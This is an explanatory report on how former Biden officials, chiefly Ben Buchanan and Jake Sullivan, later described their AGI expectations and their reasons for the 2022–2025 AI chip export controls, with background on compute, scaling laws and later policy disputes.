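# What Biden officials later said about AGI and the chip export controls

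## The officials, the chip controls and three beliefs to keep apart

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the administration of US President Joe Biden restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The controls became central to American policy toward China and have outlasted the administration in altered form. Several officials behind them have since given long interviews about what they expected of AI at the time.

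Those interviews raise the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a motive for the chip controls. According to the summary in Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, Biden's former special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025, some weeks after leaving the White House, that AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Buchanan dislikes the term but uses it to mean an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. The government gave other reasons for the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). There, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, tied them to China's military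 modernization and human rights abuses and did not mention AGI.

The officials may have had a reason in 2022 that the government did not state, or the forecast Buchanan made in 2025 may be a poor guide to what he and his colleagues thought three years earlier. Their views may also have differed, so it helps to know who they were and what each could decide.

### The White House staff and the Commerce Department

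Jake Sullivan was national security adviser throughout Biden's term, from January 2021 to January 2025. In that role he led the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy across departments. He had advised Biden when Biden was vice president and had held a senior State Department post under Hillary Clinton. In an early 2026 interview with the journalist Bob Davis for The Wire China, Sullivan explained that his phrase for the controls, "small yard, high fence," meant strict limits on a small set of technologies with national security uses and continued commercial trade in the rest.

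Tarun Chhabra ran the NSC's work on technology and national security under Sullivan from 2021 until the administration ended, first as senior director and later as a deputy assistant to the president.

Buchanan came to the White House in 2021 from academic work on cyber operations and AI, and held several posts there, including special adviser on AI. In a later post he worked with the chief of staff's office and on domestic AI policy, somewhat removed from the security staff who had prepared the chip rules. His fullest account of the rules' origins is a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. In it he credits a small group who arrived in 2021 sharing a conviction that computing power was important, and names himself, Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. He singles out Chhabra and Khan for their work on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip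 manufacturing in the United States and is separate from the export controls.

Buchanan says the group had to persuade people who were focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Sullivan and other senior staff listened, the agencies debated the proposal at length, and the government decided to act in 2022. Buchanan describes his position throughout as maximalist and says Sullivan had to weigh concerns that a technical specialist could ignore. A belief that motivated Buchanan therefore may not have motivated Sullivan, and neither man's belief necessarily explains why the government as a whole acted.

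BIS, then led by Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce, was formally responsible for the rules. It issued them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. On 16 September 2022, Sullivan argued in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. At a public briefing on 13 October, BIS staff linked the new rules to the White House by describing them as a reflection of that approach, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported to its clients. But the people who later gave the interviews worked in a different institution from those who signed the rules, and the published reasons are those of BIS.

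### The controls and their later fate

BIS issued four main packages under Biden:

- On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, to build and maintain supercomputers and to manufacture advanced chips of its own (the "October 2022 controls").
- On 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS changed the thresholds that determine which chips need a license and extended the requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
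- On 2 December 2024, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on 24 types of chip-making equipment, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, its register of foreign bodies that face special license requirements.
- On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it announced the AI Diffusion Framework in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), setting conditions on chip exports to most of the world and on exports of the weights, the learned numerical contents, of the most advanced closed AI models.

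Two days before companies were due to comply with the Diffusion Framework, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In January 2026, the administration began to consider sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). It has kept the ban on the most advanced chips, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to the Associated Press (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, ABC News, 2026).

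The H200 trade has stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Beijing had also been holding back imports. The former officials were speaking during this dispute and had a side in it. Sullivan told The Wire China that his policy would not have allowed the H200 sales, and that the sales solve China's main problem in frontier AI.

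### Compute, scaling laws and timelines

That problem is a shortage of computing power, or "compute". A modern language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and engineers usually measure the compute that went into a model by the total number of these operations. Running the finished model for users also takes compute.

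An ordinary processor does a few operations at a time, while an AI chip does a great many at once. The Diffusion Framework's threshold for model weights covered closed models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip of the H200's generation can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would take a little over three months.

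A country that cannot buy tens of thousands of such chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones, which takes more electricity and time, or try to make good ones itself. The controls addressed both routes, so they covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. They also had to apply outside the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's H200s in Taiwan. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

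The technical thresholds follow from the same arithmetic. Thousands of chips training one model must exchange results constantly, so the 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their connection speed and their computing performance. It still allowed chips with high performance but slower connections. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed as a criterion and added "performance density", which relates a chip's performance to its area, to prevent workarounds. High-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the chip, matters because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given a second chance, he would have used the density measure in 2022 and acted sooner on memory.

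The conviction that more compute would keep producing better AI rested largely on scaling laws. These are measured regularities by which AI models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In simplified form the relation for compute is

L = a / C^b

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the compute spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then lowers the error by about 11 percent, and a further tenfold increase lowers what remains by 11 percent again. Each equal step costs ten times as much as the last, but the improvement is regular enough for a laboratory to plan a large investment around it. A laboratory, or a country, with ten times the chips can expect to be a step ahead.

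In an interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan said he himself became convinced between 2018 and 2020, when these regularities became clear. He said the strongest technical signal was probably a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic, and he also cited the release of the language model GPT-3 in May of that year. Both came before he entered government. ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention, appeared in November 2022, the month after the first controls.

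A scaling law alone does not give a date for AGI. It predicts a model's error score, but not how that score relates to the ability to do a lawyer's or an engineer's work. To estimate a date, a forecaster also has to assume how fast spending on compute will grow, how long the scaling law will hold, and what level of performance would count as AGI. People who accept the same scaling law can disagree widely about each of these assumptions.

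A "timeline" is an estimate of when AGI or something close to it will arrive, and a short timeline puts the arrival within a few years. These estimates are often vague about both the event and the deadline. For example, Marketing AI Institute reports Buchanan's forecast as AGI within Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, reports it as "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. Both are short timelines, but a system could transform an economy without being able to do almost everything a person can.

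### Three separate beliefs

The interviews tend not to distinguish between three beliefs that an official could hold in different combinations. The first is that compute decides who leads in AI. The second is that AI will transform national security by changing how states fight, spy, defend their networks and develop weapons. The third, about AGI, is narrower than the other two because it specifies a level of ability and a date for reaching it.

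Sullivan and Buchanan's accounts of 2021 and 2022 are mostly about compute and national security. Sullivan told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would "transform basically everything" and that compute was central to an advantage in it. Someone who expected AGI soon might well have said the same, but his claim includes no date. When ChinaTalk asked Buchanan to look back, he said the hypotheses he brought to the White House were that AI was important for national security and that computing power was central to its development. The forecast he gave Klein in March 2025 was instead about what he expected next as of that month.

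A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Suppose that in 2022 a naval analyst who works on finding submarines notices that software for identifying a submarine's sound improves whenever her team trains a larger model on more chips. She concludes that the navy with more compute will end up with the better detector. She also thinks a good enough detector would upset the nuclear balance, because missile submarines depend on staying hidden. So she supports a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival power. But she guesses that a machine able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do is fifty years away, or will never exist. She might argue harder for the ban if she changed that guess to five years, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

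The analyst might have a colleague who expects AGI by 2027 but considers the ban useless, because he thinks the breakthrough will come from a new algorithm that runs on modest hardware. His short timeline gives him no reason to control chips, since he does not believe that compute decides the outcome.

Officials' beliefs about when AGI will arrive should affect the timing and emphasis of a policy more than the decision to have one. Stopping the sale of finished chips limits a rival's compute almost at once, while stopping the sale of chip-making equipment has much of its effect years later, when the factories that would have used it fail to produce chips. An official who expected AGI within three years would therefore have had most reason to care about the chips, and one who expected it to take decades would have cared at least as much about the equipment. The October 2022 controls covered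 both, so their contents alone don't show which expectation lay behind them.

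## The view that AGI was near and the controls bought time

In an interview with Ezra Klein, published as a New York Times podcast on 4 March 2025, Ben Buchanan forecast systems close to AGI within Donald Trump's term. This was a weaker forecast than the interview's title suggests. He also argued that the chip controls had given the United States time to prepare for such systems.

### The forecast and its hedges

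Klein (2025) opened *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* by saying that for a couple of months, people from AI companies and from government had been contacting him independently to warn that AGI was about to arrive. By AGI they meant AI that can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better than most people. They had once expected it in five to fifteen years but now expected it in two or three, and Klein thought they were right.

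Buchanan was more careful. Asked what was coming, he answered "extraordinarily capable AI systems." He did not love the term AGI but thought it would fit "in the next couple of years," and "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency." Klein then asked what such systems could do. Buchanan gave the standard definition of AGI, which covers almost any cognitive task, but immediately added that he did not know "that we'll quite see that in the next four years or so." He did expect something close to it, with systems of remarkable breadth that in some cases exceed human ability, more or less regardless of the field. When Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts" of those jobs. These quotations come from the podcast site Metacast's automatic transcript, which may have small words wrong.

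The two answers cover almost the same period, since four years from March 2025 ends shortly after Trump's term. They are consistent if Buchanan meant that people will reasonably call the coming systems AGI even though they fall short of the full definition. A system that researches case law and drafts contracts better than most lawyers, but cannot manage a year-long lawsuit, would fit his looser description but not the strict one. He called the looser kind "quite likely" and doubted the strict kind.

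Klein's title goes further than this. It presents a probability as knowledge, and it attributes one former official's view to "the government" when Trump's appointees were already in office. In his introduction, Klein also sets the standard at being better than most people at anything done on a computer, which is higher than Buchanan was willing to predict. Klein came closer to Buchanan's view in the published description of the episode, writing that Buchanan saw "AGI — or something like AGI" on the horizon.

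Klein said he had invited Buchanan partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI company. By late 2025, Buchanan was doing some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies, which he disclosed to ChinaTalk. The disclosure does not show that he had such an interest in March, but it bears on how much weight to give his later statements.

### His evidence, and the forecast in December 2026

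Buchanan gave two reasons for the forecast. The first was the trend lines he had seen in the White House, where he had no commercial reason to exaggerate. He said they "looked very clear" but did not tell Klein which measures he meant, though he later remarked that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek was no reason to think the scaling laws had broken. The second was that AI companies told officials the technology was coming "much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready. Buchanan said the companies seldom lobbied him for particular policies. The closest they came was asking for a great deal of electricity for data centers in the United States.

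The companies' message is useful evidence because their staff see new models before the public does, but it is not independent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, that the industry needs people to believe AGI is imminent to justify its valuations, and that it has convinced many officials who lack technical training. Buchanan knew the technology well enough to form his own view, but he was also hearing from the same companies.

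Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero." He argued that language models still lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as applying an abstract rule reliably to cases unlike those in training. A model trained on a huge number of multiplications still failed at long ones. OpenAI had spent two years and a lot of money on GPT-4.5, which had just disappointed many reviewers. Marcus complained that the interview left out all such evidence, and he blamed Klein more than Buchanan.

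Progress since then has been much faster than Marcus's evidence suggested, and the looser version of Buchanan's forecast has largely come true. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays the company's account that an unreleased model produced the proposed proof and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalized and verified it. Leading models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said in September that AGI was here. Whether AI meets the strict definition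 of AGI is still an open question. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on that research group's ordinary work, and none met its standard for an employee. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Astra had nearly mastered, said it was not calling the model AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Buchanan's window has a little over two years left, so his doubt about the full definition can't yet be judged.

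Some forecasters now expect a large advance in AI inside that window. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, tracks when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such a system would replace one demanding occupation, which is close to what Buchanan described, but it would not have to do almost everything a person can.

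### How the controls buy time

Klein asked why the United States needed to get to AGI before China did. Buchanan answered that it would bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and gave examples from work that intelligence agencies already do. A state with much better AI could break into more foreign networks, defend its own better, and make more use of what it collects. The United States takes far more satellite images than its analysts can look at, so software that picks out the important ones produces intelligence from images that would otherwise go unseen.

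Buchanan calls advanced chips a choke point because frontier developers cannot do without them and American controls reach most of the supply. The case for the controls is that by restricting chips, Washington can hold back everything a rival would build with them. The restriction also slows China "differentially," as he put it to Klein, because Chinese developers lose access to the chips while American developers keep buying them. A general slowdown in AI would hold back both countries and leave the gap between them unchanged.

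The resulting lead allows the country that holds it to be careful. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and discovers that its new model can help a user design a biological weapon. If fixing the problem takes six months, the company will end up three months behind, and both the company and its government will be tempted to release the model before the problem is fixed. With an eighteen-month lead, the company could make the same fix and still be a year ahead.

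Buchanan wanted the United States to use its lead for safety and coordination, possibly including with China, rather than for going faster. He prefaced this with "ideally, in my view," so it shows what he hoped for, but not whether Sullivan or the Commerce Department had the same purpose. The administration did try to coordinate to some extent. Buchanan flew to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI stated a willingness to work on safety even with competitors.

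In late 2025 he described the use of the time differently. He told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the policy was that it "buys us time," and that the country would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. By then he worried most that the American military and intelligence agencies might adopt AI too slowly. He compared them with the British and French armies, which invented the tank and then watched Germany work out how to use it. A government can pursue both safety and rapid military adoption, but the two are in some tension, since testing takes time and the tank comparison is a warning about delay.

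The argument also depends on chips remaining the main constraint. DeepSeek cast doubt on that in January 2025 with a model that rivaled leading American systems and had apparently needed much less compute. Buchanan replied that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, that the company's engineers were very good, and that its chief executive had named advanced chips, rather than money or talent, as the biggest obstacle. American companies were finding similar efficiencies. If both sides get more out of each chip, the side with more chips should still lead at the frontier, although more efficient methods let others follow at a distance. Buchanan therefore wanted tighter controls. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had obtained some chips legally and, it seemed, some by smuggling.

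Klein also raised the possibility that cutting China off from the central technology of the next era might make it a more determined competitor. Buchanan did not accept that refusing to sell a country the most advanced technology amounts to a declaration of cold war. But he had studied how states misread each other's defensive moves before entering government, and he granted that some misunderstanding was likely, though Klein thought Beijing understood perfectly well. If China responds by building its own chip industry sooner, the United States will later lose some of the time the controls gained.

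It is also unclear how useful a lead would be. Marcus asked whether a six-month lead would produce a permanent advantage or only a modest rise in national income, and he expected rivals to copy anything language models made possible almost immediately. Buchanan's argument doesn't require a permanent lead, since a temporary one can still help with testing and negotiation. But it fails if rivals copy so quickly that restricting chips produces no lead at all.

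These disagreements continue. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, measures the gap in compute instead. It estimates that strictly enforcing the controls and ending H200 sales would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times China's compute to twelve. Neither figure shows how much of the lead the controls produced, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. The study also describes a current version of Buchanan's argument, which is that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast American companies develop it, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down as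 well. Opponents of tighter controls, such as Huang, answer that they would hasten Chinese self-reliance.

The case for buying time is stronger if AGI is near. Export controls work best while a rival still depends on foreign chips, and they weaken as its own factories improve. A two-year lead is valuable if the dangerous systems arrive during those two years, but if they arrive in 2050, China may have had decades to catch up. Marcus said the controls rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near, but Buchanan later said they did not need that assumption.

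### The gap between the forecast and the policy

Toward the end of the interview, Klein said he was frustrated that people would tell him perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away, then become vague when he asked what to do about it. He thought Buchanan's account of the administration fitted this pattern. He suggested that if officials really believed such a technology was that close, they should have produced far more policy than they did.

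As Buchanan described them, most of the Biden administration's AI measures demanded little of companies. Biden's order of October 2023 required the leading companies to share the results of their safety tests, and some chief executives estimated that complying took one employee one day. The government created an AI Safety Institute to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but companies took part voluntarily. Officials asked the public whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, and in the summer of 2024 concluded that there was not yet evidence to justify it. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on using AI for national security, and in January 2025 an order to speed up the building of data centers and power plants. Of the measures Buchanan discussed, only the chip controls blocked sales that companies wanted to make.

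The gap was widest on employment. Buchanan leaned toward expecting large effects on jobs, and Klein asked what plans the White House had made for them. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but more as "an intellectual exercise" than as policy work. He said anything substantial needed Congress, which was not going to act. He had doubts about retraining workers, the usual answer, and found the available ideas unsatisfying. Klein jokingly asked whether the staff had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write up some options. The exchange revealed that government rules on using AI had been an obstacle, which Klein called "slightly damning."

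Buchanan replied that forecasting a technology and planning for it require different knowledge. An official can extend the lines on a graph and conclude that a technology is coming soon without having what Buchanan called a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. A government has to understand what an action will do before taking it, and the administration did not yet know enough to act on jobs or downloadable models. He saw the chip controls as the exception, "a robustly good thing that we could do early to buy the space" he had described.

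"Robustly good" means good across many possible futures rather than best in one. A law that taxed companies for replacing workers with AI might be wise if AI destroys millions of jobs and harmful if it mainly makes workers more productive, so the government would want to know which is happening before passing it. Buchanan thought a lead in compute would help the United States in either case, which is a coherent reason to impose chip controls before settling how to regulate AI at home. He conceded to Klein that the controls shrink Nvidia's market, but said that national security justified this and that the company was prospering anyway. People who feared China's reaction could still doubt that the controls were right.

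In the same answer, Buchanan asked for "intellectual humility." Marcus praised him for it, thinking he was admitting that AGI might not arrive on schedule. Klein wrote to Marcus that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do, not about timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. Klein's reading fits the words better, because Buchanan says immediately afterward that someone can consistently believe the technology is "coming pretty soon" without having a full plan.

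*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the interview and takes a harsher view of the same record. It argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does, while they use public money and authority to push American companies ahead. On that view, the talk was meant to justify a race, which would explain the gap Klein noticed. Buchanan's emphasis on American preeminence partly supports this view. The safety institute, the test-sharing rule and the talks in Geneva count against it, though all three were modest.

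His answer to Klein is better as a defense of the controls than as an explanation of why officials adopted them. The more futures in which a policy makes sense, the less one can infer from it about which future officials expected. An official who expected AGI in three years and one who expected it in thirty could both have called a lead in compute robustly good. The thin record in other areas is also ambiguous. Officials may have expected AGI soon and not known what to do, or few of them may have expected it soon.

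### What the forecast dates

Buchanan's forecast, made in March 2025, covered the years up to January 2029. He told Klein that the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would not arrive while it was in office, and that he and his colleagues knew in 2023 and 2024 that the effects on jobs would come later. He noted that the "new team" they were preparing for could have been Biden's own second administration. He dated the first controls to October 2022 but did not say how soon he expected AGI at the time.

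Almost everything else Buchanan dated in the interview came after those controls. The order on safety tests, the close attention to DeepSeek, and the concern about electricity supply, which took up much of 2024, all dated from late 2023. The products that most impressed the two men were newer still. Klein described Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that had written him a report in minutes as good as what his staff would typically produce in days, and Buchanan mentioned a research assistant for scientists that Google had released "quite recently." Buchanan also said the trend toward labor market disruption was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024. Klein's other contacts had shortened their timelines too, from between five and fifteen years to two or three, so an official in those circles with a typical view in 2022 may well have expected a longer wait for AGI.

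Buchanan may have had the same dates in mind all along. "The next couple of years" and the end of Trump's term fall roughly four and a half to six years after October 2022, which is long enough for the slower-acting restrictions on chip-making equipment to matter as well as the ban on finished chips.

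## The view that AGI was one possibility to plan for

Jake Sullivan has been more guarded than Buchanan about when AGI might arrive. He thinks it could come within a few years or take much longer, and that a government should prepare for both. His view matters more than Buchanan's in explaining the controls, because he ran the staff that coordinated them. But most of his remarks concern how important AI is, or why China should not have the best chips, and he seldom gave a timeline for AGI.

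### The last weeks in office

In December 2024 Sullivan spoke publicly in New York with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, mostly about the Middle East, China and Russia. According to the White House (2024) transcript, he said the chip controls were meant to stop the Chinese military from using American technology to threaten the United States and its allies, which is close to the reason BIS had published in 2022. He added that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, used to denounce the controls, but that the two sides now asked each other where economics ends and national security begins.

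Bremmer asked Sullivan what worried him most about the American AI companies over the next couple of years. Sullivan said that small companies had to be able to compete with large ones, and that he wanted the most advanced AI to stay in the United States while other countries adopted American technology. Later he said that the one thing that made him nervous was whether the country could add clean energy fast enough to power the compute it needed. He did not mention AGI, though he could easily have done so if he expected it within a couple of years. This is weak evidence that he did not expect it, since he was still in office and speaking to a general audience. Someone who thought AI was about to advance quickly would probably worry about electricity too.

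On 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the AI Diffusion Framework, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. According to the White House (2025) transcript, he mentioned China and Russia, then chose to answer "in a little bit of a different way." He called the speed with which AI would transform the world "the most consequential thing happening in the world right now," and said that it would work either for the United States or against it. His answer was about AI's importance, and it did not mention AGI or give a date. He also spoke of what was most consequential rather than what was most threatening, a distinction lost in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

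At the same briefing, another reporter asked why the administration was issuing new chip restrictions in its final days. Sullivan said officials had worked on the rule for almost a year because it was hard to keep frontier AI in the United States and allied countries while letting the rest of the world have the hardware it needed. He did not cite imminent AGI as a reason for the timing. He wanted the rule in place before he left, but pointed out that a 120-day comment period would let the next administration decide what to do with it.

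### The Axios interview

A few days later Sullivan called Axios, and the resulting *Behind the Curtain* column, published on 18 January 2025, is the most alarming account of his views. It opens with the claim that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America wins the AI arms race. The sentence is not in quotation marks, so it is the reporters' summary of what he told them.

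Even if the summary is accurate, it concerns when the competition will be decided, not when AGI will arrive. An official might think that the next few years will settle who controls the supply of chips and who writes the international rules, and still expect AGI to take decades. The column's references to "God-like powers" and the Manhattan Project are also the reporters' own, as is a passage in which they "distill" Sullivan as wanting America to perfect a technology that "many believe" will be more capable than humans. The headline and first sentence put "catastrophic" in quotation marks, but the word appears in none of the full sentences they quote from him.

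Sullivan's quoted words are more measured. He said that the results of failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative," and listed the spread of very lethal weapons, the loss of jobs and a flood of misinformation. He said that government would need a new kind of relationship with the companies because so much capability was in private hands. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer," and that the country could seize AI's opportunities if it managed the risks. In these remarks he discussed AI's importance but did not explain the chip controls.

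The column's explanation of the controls comes from other, unnamed people. The reporters wrote that every background conversation with "President Biden's high command" came back to China, and that officials calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. They paraphrased the officials as saying "Nothing else matters," and added that this was why the administration had restricted chips and chip-making tools.

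The passage is useful because the conversations took place while the officials were still in government, and because people often speak more freely in private. It supports the view that rivalry with China mattered more to them than their public statements about ethics and jobs implied. But the word "basically" shows that it is a paraphrase, and the reporters did not say whether the officials were describing their thinking in 2022 or in 2024, or what they feared China would reach first. It might have been AGI, or better targeting software and codebreaking.

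### A possibility "in the next couple of years"

Sullivan gave his only detailed answer about timing in August 2025, six months after leaving office, in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked how "AGI pilled" he was, slang for being convinced that AGI is near. Sullivan replied that people had to take seriously the possibility of transformative AI "in the next couple of years," and that he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser. He called it a "distinct possibility" on which to base policy. But he did not consider it certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about what still had to happen first.

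This is a loose statement about a date. Someone could truthfully call AGI by 2030 a distinct possibility but not a certainty whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 80 percent. Sullivan also did not say when during his four years in office he began to take AGI seriously. He recalled that demonstrations of language models "early in my time" had impressed him more than any description could. That suggests he was paying attention to the technology early, though a striking demonstration in 2021 need not have suggested AGI by 2027.

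Labenz raised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities then grow explosively. Sullivan had read it, shared it widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others said it was less so. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after he had left the White House, so his interest in it does not show when he formed his earlier views.

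Sullivan sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions, and said he was concentrating on the first three because the existential ones were "too imponderable at the moment." He said he had a hard time with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. Labenz objected that this order works only if there is time to get to the larger questions. Sullivan answered that even if *AI 2027* was right, concrete work on cyberattacks or job losses would give the government tools and habits it would need in the extreme case. That is plausible for cyber defense but less convincing for measures that need legislation, because Sullivan himself expected Congress to act only after AI had caused visible harm.

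In the interview, Sullivan also gave his fullest account of why the controls began. Labenz thought their defenders had kept changing the justification, from denying China advanced weapons, to denying it frontier AI models, to merely denying it the ability to run as many AI "workers" as the United States. Sullivan said the "original impetus" was simpler. Advanced chips help a country gain a national security advantage, China is a serious competitor, and the United States should not supply it with them. He said generative AI later made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard," meaning which technologies to restrict.

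On this account, the reason for acting came before the excitement about language models, and that excitement affected how far the controls went. But Sullivan also included "building super powerful AI", along with particular weapons, among the uses of the chips that had to be denied to China. When Labenz pressed him about the AI workers, he said that the argument left out AGI, that he wanted the United States to win that race, and that denying China compute would help. By August 2025, AGI was among his reasons for keeping the controls, but he did not say it had been a reason for starting them.

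Someone's support for a policy may be little evidence of when they expect AGI. In a discussion of data centers in the Persian Gulf, Labenz worried that someone might start a self-improving system at a huge installation in Saudi Arabia, outside American control. That worry matters most if such systems are close. Sullivan strongly agreed that frontier training should stay in the United States, but the reason he had already given was that the country should not come to depend on the Middle East for compute as it once had for oil, which would be a good reason even if AGI never arrived.

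### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan next discussed how to make decisions when experts disagree so widely. In the late 2025 interview published as ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he complained that the government and the AI companies were making strategy with "a lot of hidden assumptions." He said the right policy depends on whether AGI is close or AI will improve unevenly and within limits, yet people rarely work out how confident they are in either. He wanted technologists and strategists to identify "no-regrets moves," much like the measures Buchanan called "robustly good," and to separate them from choices that should change as evidence comes in.

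His complaint concerned strategy in 2025, so it does not show that his own staff had neglected the question. In 2022 he ran a Situation Room exercise on an AI arms race that covered "possibly even the arrival of AGI," according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. But the complaint suggests that the White House had not settled on a short timeline and built its policy on it.

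He developed the idea with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay of 27 January that Kritik Bakis later reprinted in full, ask three questions about the future:

- Will AI advance to superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it remain "bounded and jagged," excellent at some things, poor at others, and up against limits for a long period?
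- After one country makes a breakthrough, will others find it easy or hard to catch up?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or is it mainly adopting existing ones and waiting to copy American advances?

The three questions have two possible answers each, giving eight combinations, which the authors call worlds. They discuss what Washington should do in each world and address export controls directly in the four where China is racing.

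| Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Policy on export controls, or the main task where they discuss none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls to the limit of what officials can enforce |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and talent, and use the lead responsibly |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Chip controls are useless if China has its own alternative; otherwise they buy some time |
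| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block rivals or to strengthen defenses |
| No | Hard | Racing | Controls still help to slow China but should not hinder the spread of American AI |
| No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the economic gains |
| No | Easy | Racing | Controls help less and may even hurt in the contest for foreign markets |
| No | Easy | Not racing | Compete to supply the world, as countries did with 5G networks |

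In this scheme, the value of the controls depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether superintelligence arrives. If China is racing and catching up is hard, the scheme calls for controls either way, but much stricter ones with superintelligence, because even a narrow lead could then be decisive. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within weeks, by stealing a model's weights or training their own model to imitate it, restricting chips achieves less with or without superintelligence. The controls also affect which of these situations arises, since tightening them makes catching up harder.

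The authors do not say which world they think most likely. They want officials to choose the world that officials consider most probable as a "base case" and test every proposal against it. Officials should then take precautions against the most dangerous worlds, including the one in which both countries race for a superintelligence that is hard to copy, even if they think those worlds unlikely. A good precaution works in several worlds, can be reversed, and does little damage if the base case is wrong.

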